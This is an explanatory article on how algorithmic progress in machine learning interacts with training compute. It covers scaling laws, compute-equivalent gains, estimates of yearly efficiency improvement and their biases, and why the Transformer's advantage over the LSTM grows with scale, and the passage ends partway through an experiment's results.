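# Do better machine-learning methods depend on large compute? How algorithmic progress and scale work together

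## What does it mean for a method and compute to be complements?

Machine-learning systems improve for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more compute, which means more arithmetic on more and faster chips. Researchers also find better methods, such as new network designs, better rules for updating a network as it learns, and better ways to choose a model's size for a given budget. Forecasts of AI progress commonly estimate the two contributions separately. The division is relevant to what would happen to AI if the supply of chips stopped growing, and to an old argument in the field, known from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay as the "bitter lesson", that general methods able to use ever more computation win out over hand-built ones.

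Methods and compute can be accounted for separately only if a method is worth the same at any amount of compute. This may not be true of some methods, and the usual example is the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other. Any better method is a substitute for compute in the sense that it reaches the same result with less. Whether it is also a complement depends on how that saving changes as training runs grow, and people use the word "complement" in at least four different senses.

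### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training a Transformer language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

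A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, measured on text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text can usually continue in several reasonable ways. The excess loss is the amount above this unavoidable minimum, and it is the only part that better training can reduce.

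Researchers who train many models of different sizes usually find that the loss falls along a smooth curve, and they fit a formula to it, a scaling law:

L = E + A·C^(-a)

Here L is the loss, C the training compute, E the floor, A a constant that sets the height of the curve, and a the scaling exponent. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − a·log C. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the excess loss, L − E, then appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the exponent is its steepness. Exponents for language are small. With a = 0.10, ten times the compute cuts excess loss by 21%, and halving it takes about 1,000 times the compute. With a = 0.08, halving it takes about 5,800 times the compute, even though the two curves can look almost alike.

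Kaplan and colleagues wrote their law without a floor, though they noted that the curve had to flatten somewhere. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, published later the same year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added a floor for images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted it as the entropy of the data, the randomness that no model can remove, and the loss above it as what the model still has to learn. For language, they could not estimate a meaningful floor even with the largest models of the day.

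The loss floor is still hard to estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set it at 1.9 nats (natural-log units) per token for web text and list other groups' fits on broadly similar text, which range from 1.68 to 2.01. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for text in 512-byte passages. The best released model in that comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, scores 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scores 0.682. Their losses differ by about 7%, but DeepSeek's excess loss, the amount above the floor, is twice Kimi's. If the floor were 0.55, the ratio would be 1.5. Zhao warns that such errors carry over into the fitted exponent.

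A scaling law also summarises only runs that share a dataset, an optimizer and a way of splitting text into tokens, and Zhao treats it as an empirical fit that can fail when any of these changes. It is less settled why the curve should be a power law. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) attributes the shape to the data: the frequencies of patterns in text fall off as a power law, and more training lets a model learn rarer ones. If data alone fixed the exponent, a new method could lower the curve but not steepen it. Gundlach and colleagues cite some earlier studies that found nearly the same exponent across network designs and others that found a steeper curve for the Transformer.

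### One number for the worth of a method

Methods improve different things by different amounts, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert every improvement into compute. Train a model without the new technique, using compute C, and measure its performance. Train another with the technique, again using C, and measure that. Then estimate the compute C′ at which the old approach would have matched the better result. The compute-equivalent gain is

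gain = C′ / C

so a gain of 5 means that the old approach needs five times the compute to keep up. One of their cases is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its makers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-3 took roughly 20 times the compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

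The ratio can be large because the method is strong or because extra compute barely helps the baseline. Using a simple fitted trend, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for Minerva, a Google model with additional training on scientific text, as 5 on one set of mathematics problems and 1,700 on a harder set. They thought some of these figures were implausibly high and attributed this to the fitted trend. Loss is a more stable measure than a test score because it keeps falling over a wide range of compute.

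A single number can describe a method's gain if the gain is the same in every run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes this case as a parallel shift, in which the new method moves the whole line to the left on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute. A method can also change the line's slope, so that the horizontal distance between the old and new lines varies with compute. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to reach the same loss as the old method does with C. The gain is scale-invariant if f is roughly constant and scale-dependent otherwise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the difference with one method that doubles efficiency at both 10^15 and 10^25 FLOP and another whose gain grows from twofold to 1,000-fold over that range.

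### Two curves with different exponents

How a gain grows with scale follows directly from the scaling law. Suppose the old method has exponent a, the new one has a larger exponent b, both have the same floor, and both reach the same loss at some compute C0. Call the excess loss at that point R. Then

old: excess loss = R·(C/C0)^(-a)

new: excess loss = R·(C/C0)^(-b)

Take a run of the new method with compute C_new. The old method matches it when (C_old/C0)^a = (C_new/C0)^b, and solving for C_old gives

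gain = C_old / C_new = (C_new/C0)^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is (A_old/A_new)^(1/a) at every scale, so the two lines are parallel but at different heights. If b exceeds a, the gain grows as a power law in compute and has no upper limit within the formula.

If the old exponent is 0.08, the new one is 0.10, and the crossing point is 10^16 FLOP, then b/a − 1 is 0.25. A new-method run of 10^20 FLOP is 10^4 times the crossing point, so its gain is 10^4 to the power 0.25, or 10. At 10^24 FLOP the gain is 100. Below the crossing point, the old method is more efficient. At 10^12 FLOP the gain is 0.1, so the new method needs ten times as much compute as the old one.

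These figures start from the new method's run, following Davidson and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's run, which changes the formula to (C_old/C0)^(1 − a/b). The exponent is 0.2 in this example.

| Compute of the starting run | Gain if the starting run uses the new method | Gain if it uses the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 FLOP | 0.1× | 0.16× |
| 10^16 FLOP | 1× | 1× |
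| 10^20 FLOP | 10× | 6.3× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100× | 40× |

The two columns differ because they compare different pairs of runs. A new-method run at 10^20 FLOP reaches the same loss as an old-method run at 10^21, whereas an old-method run at 10^20 reaches the same loss as a new-method run at about 1.6 × 10^19. Davidson and colleagues point out that this ambiguity disappears only when the gain is scale-invariant. For a scale-dependent method, "a gain of 10×" is incomplete unless the writer states which method's compute it refers to or what loss both runs reach.

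Whether the new method's advantage appears to grow with compute also depends on how it is measured. In the example, the new method's excess loss is 17% lower than the old one's when both use 10^20 FLOP, and 31% lower at 10^24. But the absolute gap in loss is widest near 7 × 10^20 FLOP and then narrows, because both curves approach the same floor. On an ordinary chart of loss, the advantage would seem to shrink between that point and 10^24 FLOP, even though the compute-equivalent gain of a new-method run rises from about 16 to 100 over the same range.

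Small errors in the exponents also matter more the further the curves are extended. If the new exponent were 0.095 instead of 0.10, the gain at 10^24 FLOP would be about 32 instead of 100. The loss floor doesn't distort the comparison as long as both methods share it and both runs have been done, because equal loss then means equal excess loss. It does matter when researchers extend fitted curves to runs that nobody has done.

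### The same effect in ordinary algorithms

Sorting algorithms show this pattern, which computer scientists have known for decades. A simple way to sort a list of n items takes on the order of n² steps, and a better one takes about n log n. The ratio is n / log n, which is about 100 for a thousand items, 50,000 for a million and 33 million for a billion (with logarithms to base 2). How much better the second algorithm is therefore depends on n.

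Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, measured how much this matters across the field. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where the algorithms in each family give exact solutions to the same problem. They calculated the average yearly improvement for 110 of these families at three problem sizes and compared it with the improvement in computer chips.

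| Problem size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Every row covers the same algorithms and years, and only the problem size changes. For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms overtake gains from hardware at about a trillion items. Their simplest example is a switch from n steps to log n steps, which halves the work for n = 4 (from 4 steps to 2) and cuts it fourfold for n = 16 (from 16 to 4). In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total improvement over the years is 15-fold for a hundred items and about 4 million-fold for a hundred million.

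Even on large problems, just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The estimates also leave out constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 100·n steps counts the same as one that takes n. This could overstate the gains from new algorithms that are faster only on enormous inputs, such as the best-known fast methods for multiplying matrices. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the constants for 65% of the families and found almost no systematic inflation.

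The constants determine where the better method starts to win, as the crossing point does in the worked example, and the growth rates determine how large its advantage becomes after that. The parallel between sorting and training is limited in two ways. A mathematician can prove that an algorithm takes n log n steps at every n, but a scaling exponent is measured over a limited range. Also, a larger sorting job is a larger input with one right answer, whereas a larger training run produces a better answer.

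### Four claims behind one word

In the weakest sense people use, a method and compute are complements when the method saves a fixed percentage of compute, so larger runs save more in absolute terms. A method with a constant gain of 2 saves 5 × 10^17 FLOP in a run that would have taken 10^18, and 5 × 10^23 in a run that would have taken 10^24. The larger developer saves a million times as much compute and has correspondingly more reason to pay for the research. But the proportional benefit is the same at every scale. With an exponent of 0.10, the method always lowers excess loss by about 7%, and a measurement on a small run carries over to a large one.

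Scale dependence is the stronger claim that the multiplier itself rises with compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call such advances compute-dependent. These advances include methods that do little or even some harm at the baseline and help only with more compute. When methods are scale-dependent, part of the apparent progress in methods comes from growth in compute. In the worked example, a developer who adopted the new method at 10^20 FLOP and later moved to runs of 10^24 FLOP, changing nothing else, would see its measured gain rise from 10 to 100.

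A different claim, about research rather than use, is that finding a good method, or confirming that it is good, takes large compute. Scale dependence makes this more likely. Someone limited to runs of 10^12 FLOP would find the new method ten times less compute-efficient than the old one and would probably drop it, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that useful methods have gone unnoticed this way. Forethought adds that large runs make a scale-dependent method easier to recognise, because it outperforms the old method even when badly built. Suppose a clumsy first version of the new method needs three times the compute of a polished one. To match an old-method run of 10^18 FLOP, the polished version needs 2.5 times less compute than the old method, so the clumsy version needs more than the old method. To match a run of 10^24 FLOP, the polished version needs 40 times less, so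 the clumsy version still needs about 13 times less.

But a method can depend on scale without taking much compute to discover. Sanderson and colleagues stress that their label refers to the scale at which a method's benefits appear, not the scale at which somebody thought of it, and that researchers often first identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments. A series of small runs can reveal a steeper slope before the lines cross, if the slopes are measured precisely enough. A constant gain can also take a lot of compute to establish, because researchers don't know beforehand that it is constant and have to test it at several sizes instead of one.

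Finally, a method may make larger amounts of compute usable. Gundlach and colleagues point to techniques for splitting one model across many chips, which make large training runs feasible without reducing the arithmetic, and to normalization methods (which keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range), which save modest amounts of compute but make training much more stable. In their own experiments, AdamW, now the common rule for updating a network, had a compute-equivalent gain of only 1.67 over plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest such rule, when each update used 64 samples of text. With more than 128 samples per update, they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD, although they acknowledge that better settings might change this. Large runs need many samples per update to keep many chips busy at once, so a developer without a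 rule that works at that size would lose much more than the factor of 1.67 suggests. Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of such methods because it is based on how much compute the old method would need to catch up. If the old method stops improving or cannot run at that size, no amount of compute is enough and the gain has no finite value.

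## How fast have methods improved, and what do the measurements assume?

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain from everything researchers changed in a year, rather than from one method. Nobody can observe the overall quality of methods directly, so most studies measure the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Published central estimates range from less than 2x to about 60x a year. Almost all assume that better methods save the same percentage of compute in small runs as in large ones.

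### Following one level of accuracy

The simplest way to measure progress is to track the least compute needed to match an early model's performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, as the baseline. Its top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They retrained later networks, mostly from public code with its suggested settings, and counted the arithmetic each one needed to match that score. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Chips improving at the historical rate of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

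EfficientNet-b0 saved compute by needing 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, needed 11 times fewer passes but 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass, so its total compute fell by a factor of 4.3.

Small training choices affect these figures. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. Hernandez and Brown replaced the usual stepwise cuts in the learning rate (the size of each update) with a smooth decline. This often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold but hardly changed their final accuracy.

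The choice of target can matter even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) calculated that it could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten. Early networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, which makes better methods seem to explain nearly everything. This would happen if performance improved faster with compute for newer methods than for older ones, because the difference in the compute they need would then grow as the target got harder.

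Hernandez and Brown also combined their result with the growth of the largest training runs, which used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012. They estimated that "effective compute", the amount the old methods would have needed to do as well, had risen 7.5 million-fold, which implies a 25-fold gain from better methods. But they had measured the gain on networks that only matched AlexNet, so multiplying it by the growth of the largest runs is correct only if the gain is the same at every scale.

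### Fitting a formula to many models

Researchers can avoid picking a single target by fitting one formula to many models of different dates and sizes. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image recognition, starting from a dataset of 124 ImageNet models. They used the results in the original publications, at the scale the inventors chose, because some methods might show their advantages only at that scale. Their formula gives each model an effective compute score:

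score = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

A second score does the same for data, and accuracy depends on both. A publication date one year later raises the compute score by the same amount as a 2.8-fold increase in compute (1.03 units of ln(compute)). The reported estimate is slightly slower, with compute needs halving every nine months, or 2.5x a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, or 8x to 1.4x a year.

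They also divided the gain in accuracy among methods, compute and data. Because the split depends on which is upgraded first, they averaged over every possible order, using a technique from game theory known as Shapley values. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, methods accounted for 65% of the gain and compute for 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a much larger network, methods and compute accounted for 44% each and data for the remaining 12%.

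Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the same approach to text. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard sets of text and could use about 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. Their preferred formula has no loss floor, because their data could not pin one down:

L = (A/N^α)·e^(−α_year·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−β_year·t)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The first part of the loss shrinks as models grow and the second as datasets grow. Each part also shrinks with time, as if N or D had grown. One year of progress is equivalent to multiplying the dataset by e^(β_year/β), so β_year/β is the yearly growth rate of effective data. Adding the matching rate for parameters gives the rate for compute. The exponents α and β are the same for every year and every network design.

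The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, which means it fell by roughly 3x a year. The interval for the halving time is about 2 to 22 months, or a fall of 1.5x to 64x a year. Many later works, including *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), still quote the narrower interval of roughly 5 to 14 months from the first version of the paper.

Such differences compound quickly. The central estimate implies that methods improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. A halving every 22 months would make it 30-fold, and a halving every 2 months would make it more than 10^16, which is implausible. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues were sceptical of the fast end of this range, and they never observed a gain of even 10,000x between any two models in their data. They cautioned that the extrapolation ignores how gains depend on scale and that their formula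 counts better training data as progress in methods.

Anson Ho and his co-authors estimated that compute for language models grew about a million-fold over those nine years and contributed more than methods did. Their Shapley analysis attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute scaling and 5–40% to methods. It is less certain how much of the gain from methods came from better use of data and how much from better use of parameters. The language study found that nearly all of it was better use of data, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu found no clear sign of that in vision. Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters, although the overall rate of progress was more stable.

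### Current estimates

Newer models make both techniques harder to use. Developers often do not disclose training compute, and models soon reach nearly full marks on a benchmark, so no single test covers many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the second problem by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related capability C to training compute F:

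C = k·log F + b

Here k is the extra capability that more compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To separate the two, k was estimated within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. Three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama, and their average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

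The rate is sensitive to k because k is small and is in the denominator. Using Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4x a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20x. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1x to 50x. Results from other approaches in the same paper also vary. Estimating k from all models together gives 2.7x, but this probably understates progress, because later models also had better methods and the calculation counts some of the resulting improvement as an effect of compute. A regression on compute and release date gives 20x. Following fixed capability levels gives a median of 10x, with results from 2x to 400x.

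The last approach can be far off over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about five times less training compute. Extrapolating that monthly rate to a year gives a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reduces the noise by drawing a line for each of many capability levels and averaging the slopes. The weighted average is about 60x a year and the median 16x. This technique measures catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute later developers need to repeat what others have already done. They can do so partly by training on a larger model's output, and the usual count of training compute excludes the compute used to make the larger model.

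The two techniques can give different results even on the same data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its fitted formula gives a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency from progress shared across the field, or roughly 3.5x a year, since the middles of the periods compared are about 1.6 years apart. Over about the same time, the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score on the test fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Part of the larger drop reflects unusually efficient individual models and developers, which the fitted formula counts separately from shared progress.

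In February 2026, Epoch AI published Anson Ho's survey of these estimates. Ho's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. Ho presents this as a judgement that could easily change. Unlike the 2024 study's estimate, it includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. As a check, Ho compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same training compute and did much worse on a general knowledge test. That comparison suggests only 2x to 5x a year.

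| Study | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | One accuracy level, images, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Fitted formula, images | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Fitted formula, text, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Fitted formula, combined benchmarks | 6x | 1x–50x |
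| MIRI | Many capability levels, combined benchmarks | 16x (median), 60x (weighted average) | 2x–200x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Fitted formula, MMLU-Pro | About 3.5x | None given |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Judgement from the literature | 10x | 2x–50x |

Other publications from 2026 have not narrowed the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3x to 60x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, combines older training estimates with one from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which is based on what users pay. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. Restricting the data to open models, to limit the effects of competition, and removing the fall in hardware prices leaves about 3x a year. The October paper treats the similarity between this figure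 and the older training estimates as agreement, but the similarity is fairly weak support because a change can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

### If progress changes the slope

In the Rosetta Stone formula, a higher b shifts the line of capability against log compute sideways, and a higher k makes it steeper. If the old line has values k and b and the new one k′ and b′, a new-method run with compute F has a gain of

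ln(gain) = [(b′ − b) + (k′ − k)·ln F] / k

If k rises, the gain grows as a power of compute, as it does for loss curves with different exponents. Suppose k rises by a tenth, from 0.168 to 0.185, and the lines cross at 10^21 FLOP, where the new method saves no compute. At 10^25 FLOP, its gain is 2.5x and it adds about 0.15 capability units, half of what the paper attributes to a year of better methods.

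No single yearly rate can describe such a change. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that compute needs could be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. They also consider developers whose compute stays fixed. A sideways shift gives these developers the same gain in capability whatever their compute budgets, while a steeper line could give those with large budgets a much bigger gain than those with small ones.

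The usual calculation holds the slope k constant, so it would count the growing gain from a single change in k as continual improvement in methods. If k rose once by a quarter and training compute then grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, measured progress would be about 1.4x a year without any further discoveries. They argue that growth in compute may explain most measured progress in this way.

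Existing data on released models cannot settle how much of the progress is of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough frontier models at widely different scales to test it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried versions of their formula with different or changing exponents, and these predicted unseen results almost as well as the preferred version. They also modelled the Transformer as cutting the loss by a fixed percentage, with no exponent of its own, so their formula could not have shown a gain that grew strongly with compute. Their estimates of the Transformer's gain over earlier designs, 8.4x at 10^22 FLOP and 9.6x at 10^25, therefore do not show that the gain barely depends on scale.

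### Labs that differ within the same year

Even if the slope is constant, the formula of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this could distort the result. Whitfill looks only at the dataset part of the formula, since the argument for model size is the same, and adds a term ε for how much better a lab's methods are than the average for that year. Taking logarithms gives

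ln L = constant − β·ln D − β_year·t − β·ε

The researcher can see the loss, the dataset size D and the date, but not ε. This is a problem mainly if ε is related to D, and it probably is, because labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, for example in small experiments.

If labs with better methods also use more data, their models have a lower loss for both reasons, but the regression attributes both effects to the data. Its estimate of β is then too high, which makes the estimated yearly rate of progress, β_year/β, too low. If labs with better methods use less data, β is underestimated and progress looks too fast. Both are plausible. A company with strong engineers may have both the best methods and the largest datasets, while a company whose methods are already good enough to beat its competitors may see no reason to pay for more data.

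Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact figures depend on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

The real error could be larger. Controlled experiments that keep the method fixed and vary only the scale put β at about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, a first correction would divide the growth rate by about nine. A 3x yearly improvement would become 1.13x, and the 22,000-fold gain over nine years would become threefold.

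There are reasons not to apply this correction as it stands. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the low β to the scale of the models in their data. The correction also adjusts only β, but by Whitfill's equations, selection strong enough to lower β that far would also inflate β_year, because the regression would attribute some of the gains from larger datasets to the passage of time. Adjusting both makes the true rate of progress negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster. Methods presumably did not get worse, so selection is unlikely to explain the entire gap in β, though it could explain enough to matter.

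Mertens and colleagues find evidence that labs differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. They estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much as those at the 10th. It is unclear in which direction these differences bias the usual estimates of progress. Developers of larger models appear somewhat less efficient, which would mean that the estimates are too high, but the relationship is not statistically significant.

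Their rate of roughly 3.5x a year accounts for lasting differences between developers and is still close to the 2024 estimate, which is evidence against a ninefold error. Such an error remains possible because a developer's methods also vary from one model to the next, and because their formula, too, uses the same slope for every developer and period. To address this, Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers assign the method and the amount of compute themselves.

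## Why does the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grow with compute?

Researchers have run controlled experiments of this kind on the best-known change of method in language modelling, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. The LSTM (long short-term memory) dates from 1997 and was still a leading network for text when a team at Google published the Transformer in 2017. In the experiments, the Transformer's compute savings over the LSTM grow with the size of the run. Transformers could be more valuable in large runs for two reasons. They keep parallel chips busier, and they make better use of words far back in the text. Measuring the gain in FLOP captures only the better use of distant text.

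### How the two networks process text

An LSTM goes through a text one token at a time. After each token it updates a memory c, a list of numbers whose length stays the same however long the text is, and an output h, from which it predicts the next token. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, use a version of the update that, slightly simplified, is

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + (1 − f_t)·z_t

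h_t = o_t·s(c_t)

Here z_t is new content, which the network computes from the current token and its previous output, h_(t−1). The forget gate f_t holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory stays. The output gate o_t sets how much of the memory reaches the output, and the function s keeps the numbers in a limited range. The gates also depend on h_(t−1), so a chip has to finish token 499 before it can start on token 500.

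A Transformer has no running memory. As Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Attention Is All You Need*, the network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query q of token i with the key k of every token j and averages the values v, giving more weight to the closest matches:

weight(i, j) ∝ exp(q_i·k_j / √d_k)

output_i = sum over j of weight(i, j)·v_j

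The weights for each token add up to 1, and d_k is the length of a key. In a language model, the sum runs only over tokens up to i, so the network cannot use later tokens. A small network then processes each token separately, and the procedure repeats over several layers. Because the full text is available during training, chips can process all its tokens at once within each layer. A Transformer has to go token by token only when it generates new text.

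Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer for a text of n tokens and vectors of length d:

| | Arithmetic per layer | Steps that must run in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | Grows as n²·d | Constant | Constant |
| Recurrent layer (such as an LSTM) | Grows as n·d² | Grows as n | Grows as n |

### Time per FLOP and loss per FLOP

The middle column is about time. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) distinguishes a model's total FLOP from its sequential FLOP, the operations that must run one after another even with unlimited parallel hardware. An LSTM can have many more sequential FLOP than a Transformer with the same total FLOP.

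An LSTM must process each text one token at a time, but developers can partly make up for this by training it on many texts at once. Kaplan and colleagues used 512 texts of 1,024 tokens for each update of their Transformers, which gives the chips 524,288 tokens to process in parallel in each layer. An LSTM trained on the same data can process only 512 tokens at each of 1,024 steps, one from each text. To match the Transformer's parallel work per step, it would need 524,288 texts, or 537 million tokens, for every update. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that returns diminish beyond roughly 1–2 million tokens per update for their largest models. It therefore gets harder to keep all the chips busy with an LSTM as a run uses more of them.

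The last column of the table is about learning. Training sends an error signal back from each prediction through the steps that led to it. Each step along the direct route through an LSTM's memory multiplies the signal by the forget gate. With a gate of 0.98, about 36% of the signal is left after 50 tokens and less than 2% after 200. A gate closer to 1 preserves more of the signal, but in the LSTM version above it also leaves less room for new content. A Transformer connects any two tokens directly, so the signal does not have to pass through the tokens between them.

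LSTMs make limited use of distant text. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) shuffled, replaced or removed earlier words and measured how much worse an LSTM's predictions became. The model used about 200 tokens of context on average, and it used the most recent 50 very differently from everything before them.

This difference could grow with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a Transformer's loss falls steadily with a token's position in the text, because later tokens have more context, and that larger models benefit more from that context. They also found that a model learns short-range patterns early in training and longer-range ones later. A small or short run would therefore learn mostly patterns that an LSTM can also learn, while a large run would learn more from distant text. This explanation is plausible, but these observations do not establish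 it as the cause.

A compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP excludes the Transformer's advantage in training time, because two runs of 10^20 FLOP count the same even if one takes a week and the other a year. It therefore understates the practical value of the Transformer and of other methods that make large runs feasible.

### Early comparisons

The first evidence came from machine translation. Vaswani and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches human ones. From English to German, their smaller Transformer scored 27.3 with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, while Google's earlier recurrent system scored 24.6 with seven times as much. From English to French, the larger Transformer scored 41.8, while the recurrent system used six times as much compute and scored 39.9.

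These ratios mix the two advantages. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute from training time and chip speed instead of counting operations. Their figures for both Transformers imply 9.5 trillion FLOP per second per chip. This method counts the time a chip spends waiting for the previous token as computation, which could inflate the totals for recurrent systems. The comparison also covers too few sizes to show whether the gain grows with compute.

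In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes on the same text, all with 1,024-token contexts. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens. This fits the explanation that Transformers make better use of distant text. Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against the number of parameters, not compute, but the two kinds of network do a similar amount of arithmetic per parameter for each token when texts are short.

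Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, measured scaling exponents for compute directly, using 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands and queries. Their models processed audio at 100 frames a second and predicted the next ten frames. The loss curves for LSTMs and Transformers approached the same floor, and the excess loss above it fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. Halving the excess loss therefore took 63.5 times the compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times with a Transformer.

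At small sizes, however, the LSTMs were better. Droppo and Elibol concluded that Transformers would eventually become more efficient if the trends continued.

### The MIT experiment on text

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, made the same comparison for language. They trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a large collection of web text. Every run used 40 tokens per parameter, in sequences of 128 tokens. They took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards, subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law:

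Transformer: excess loss = 86.2·C^(-0.093)

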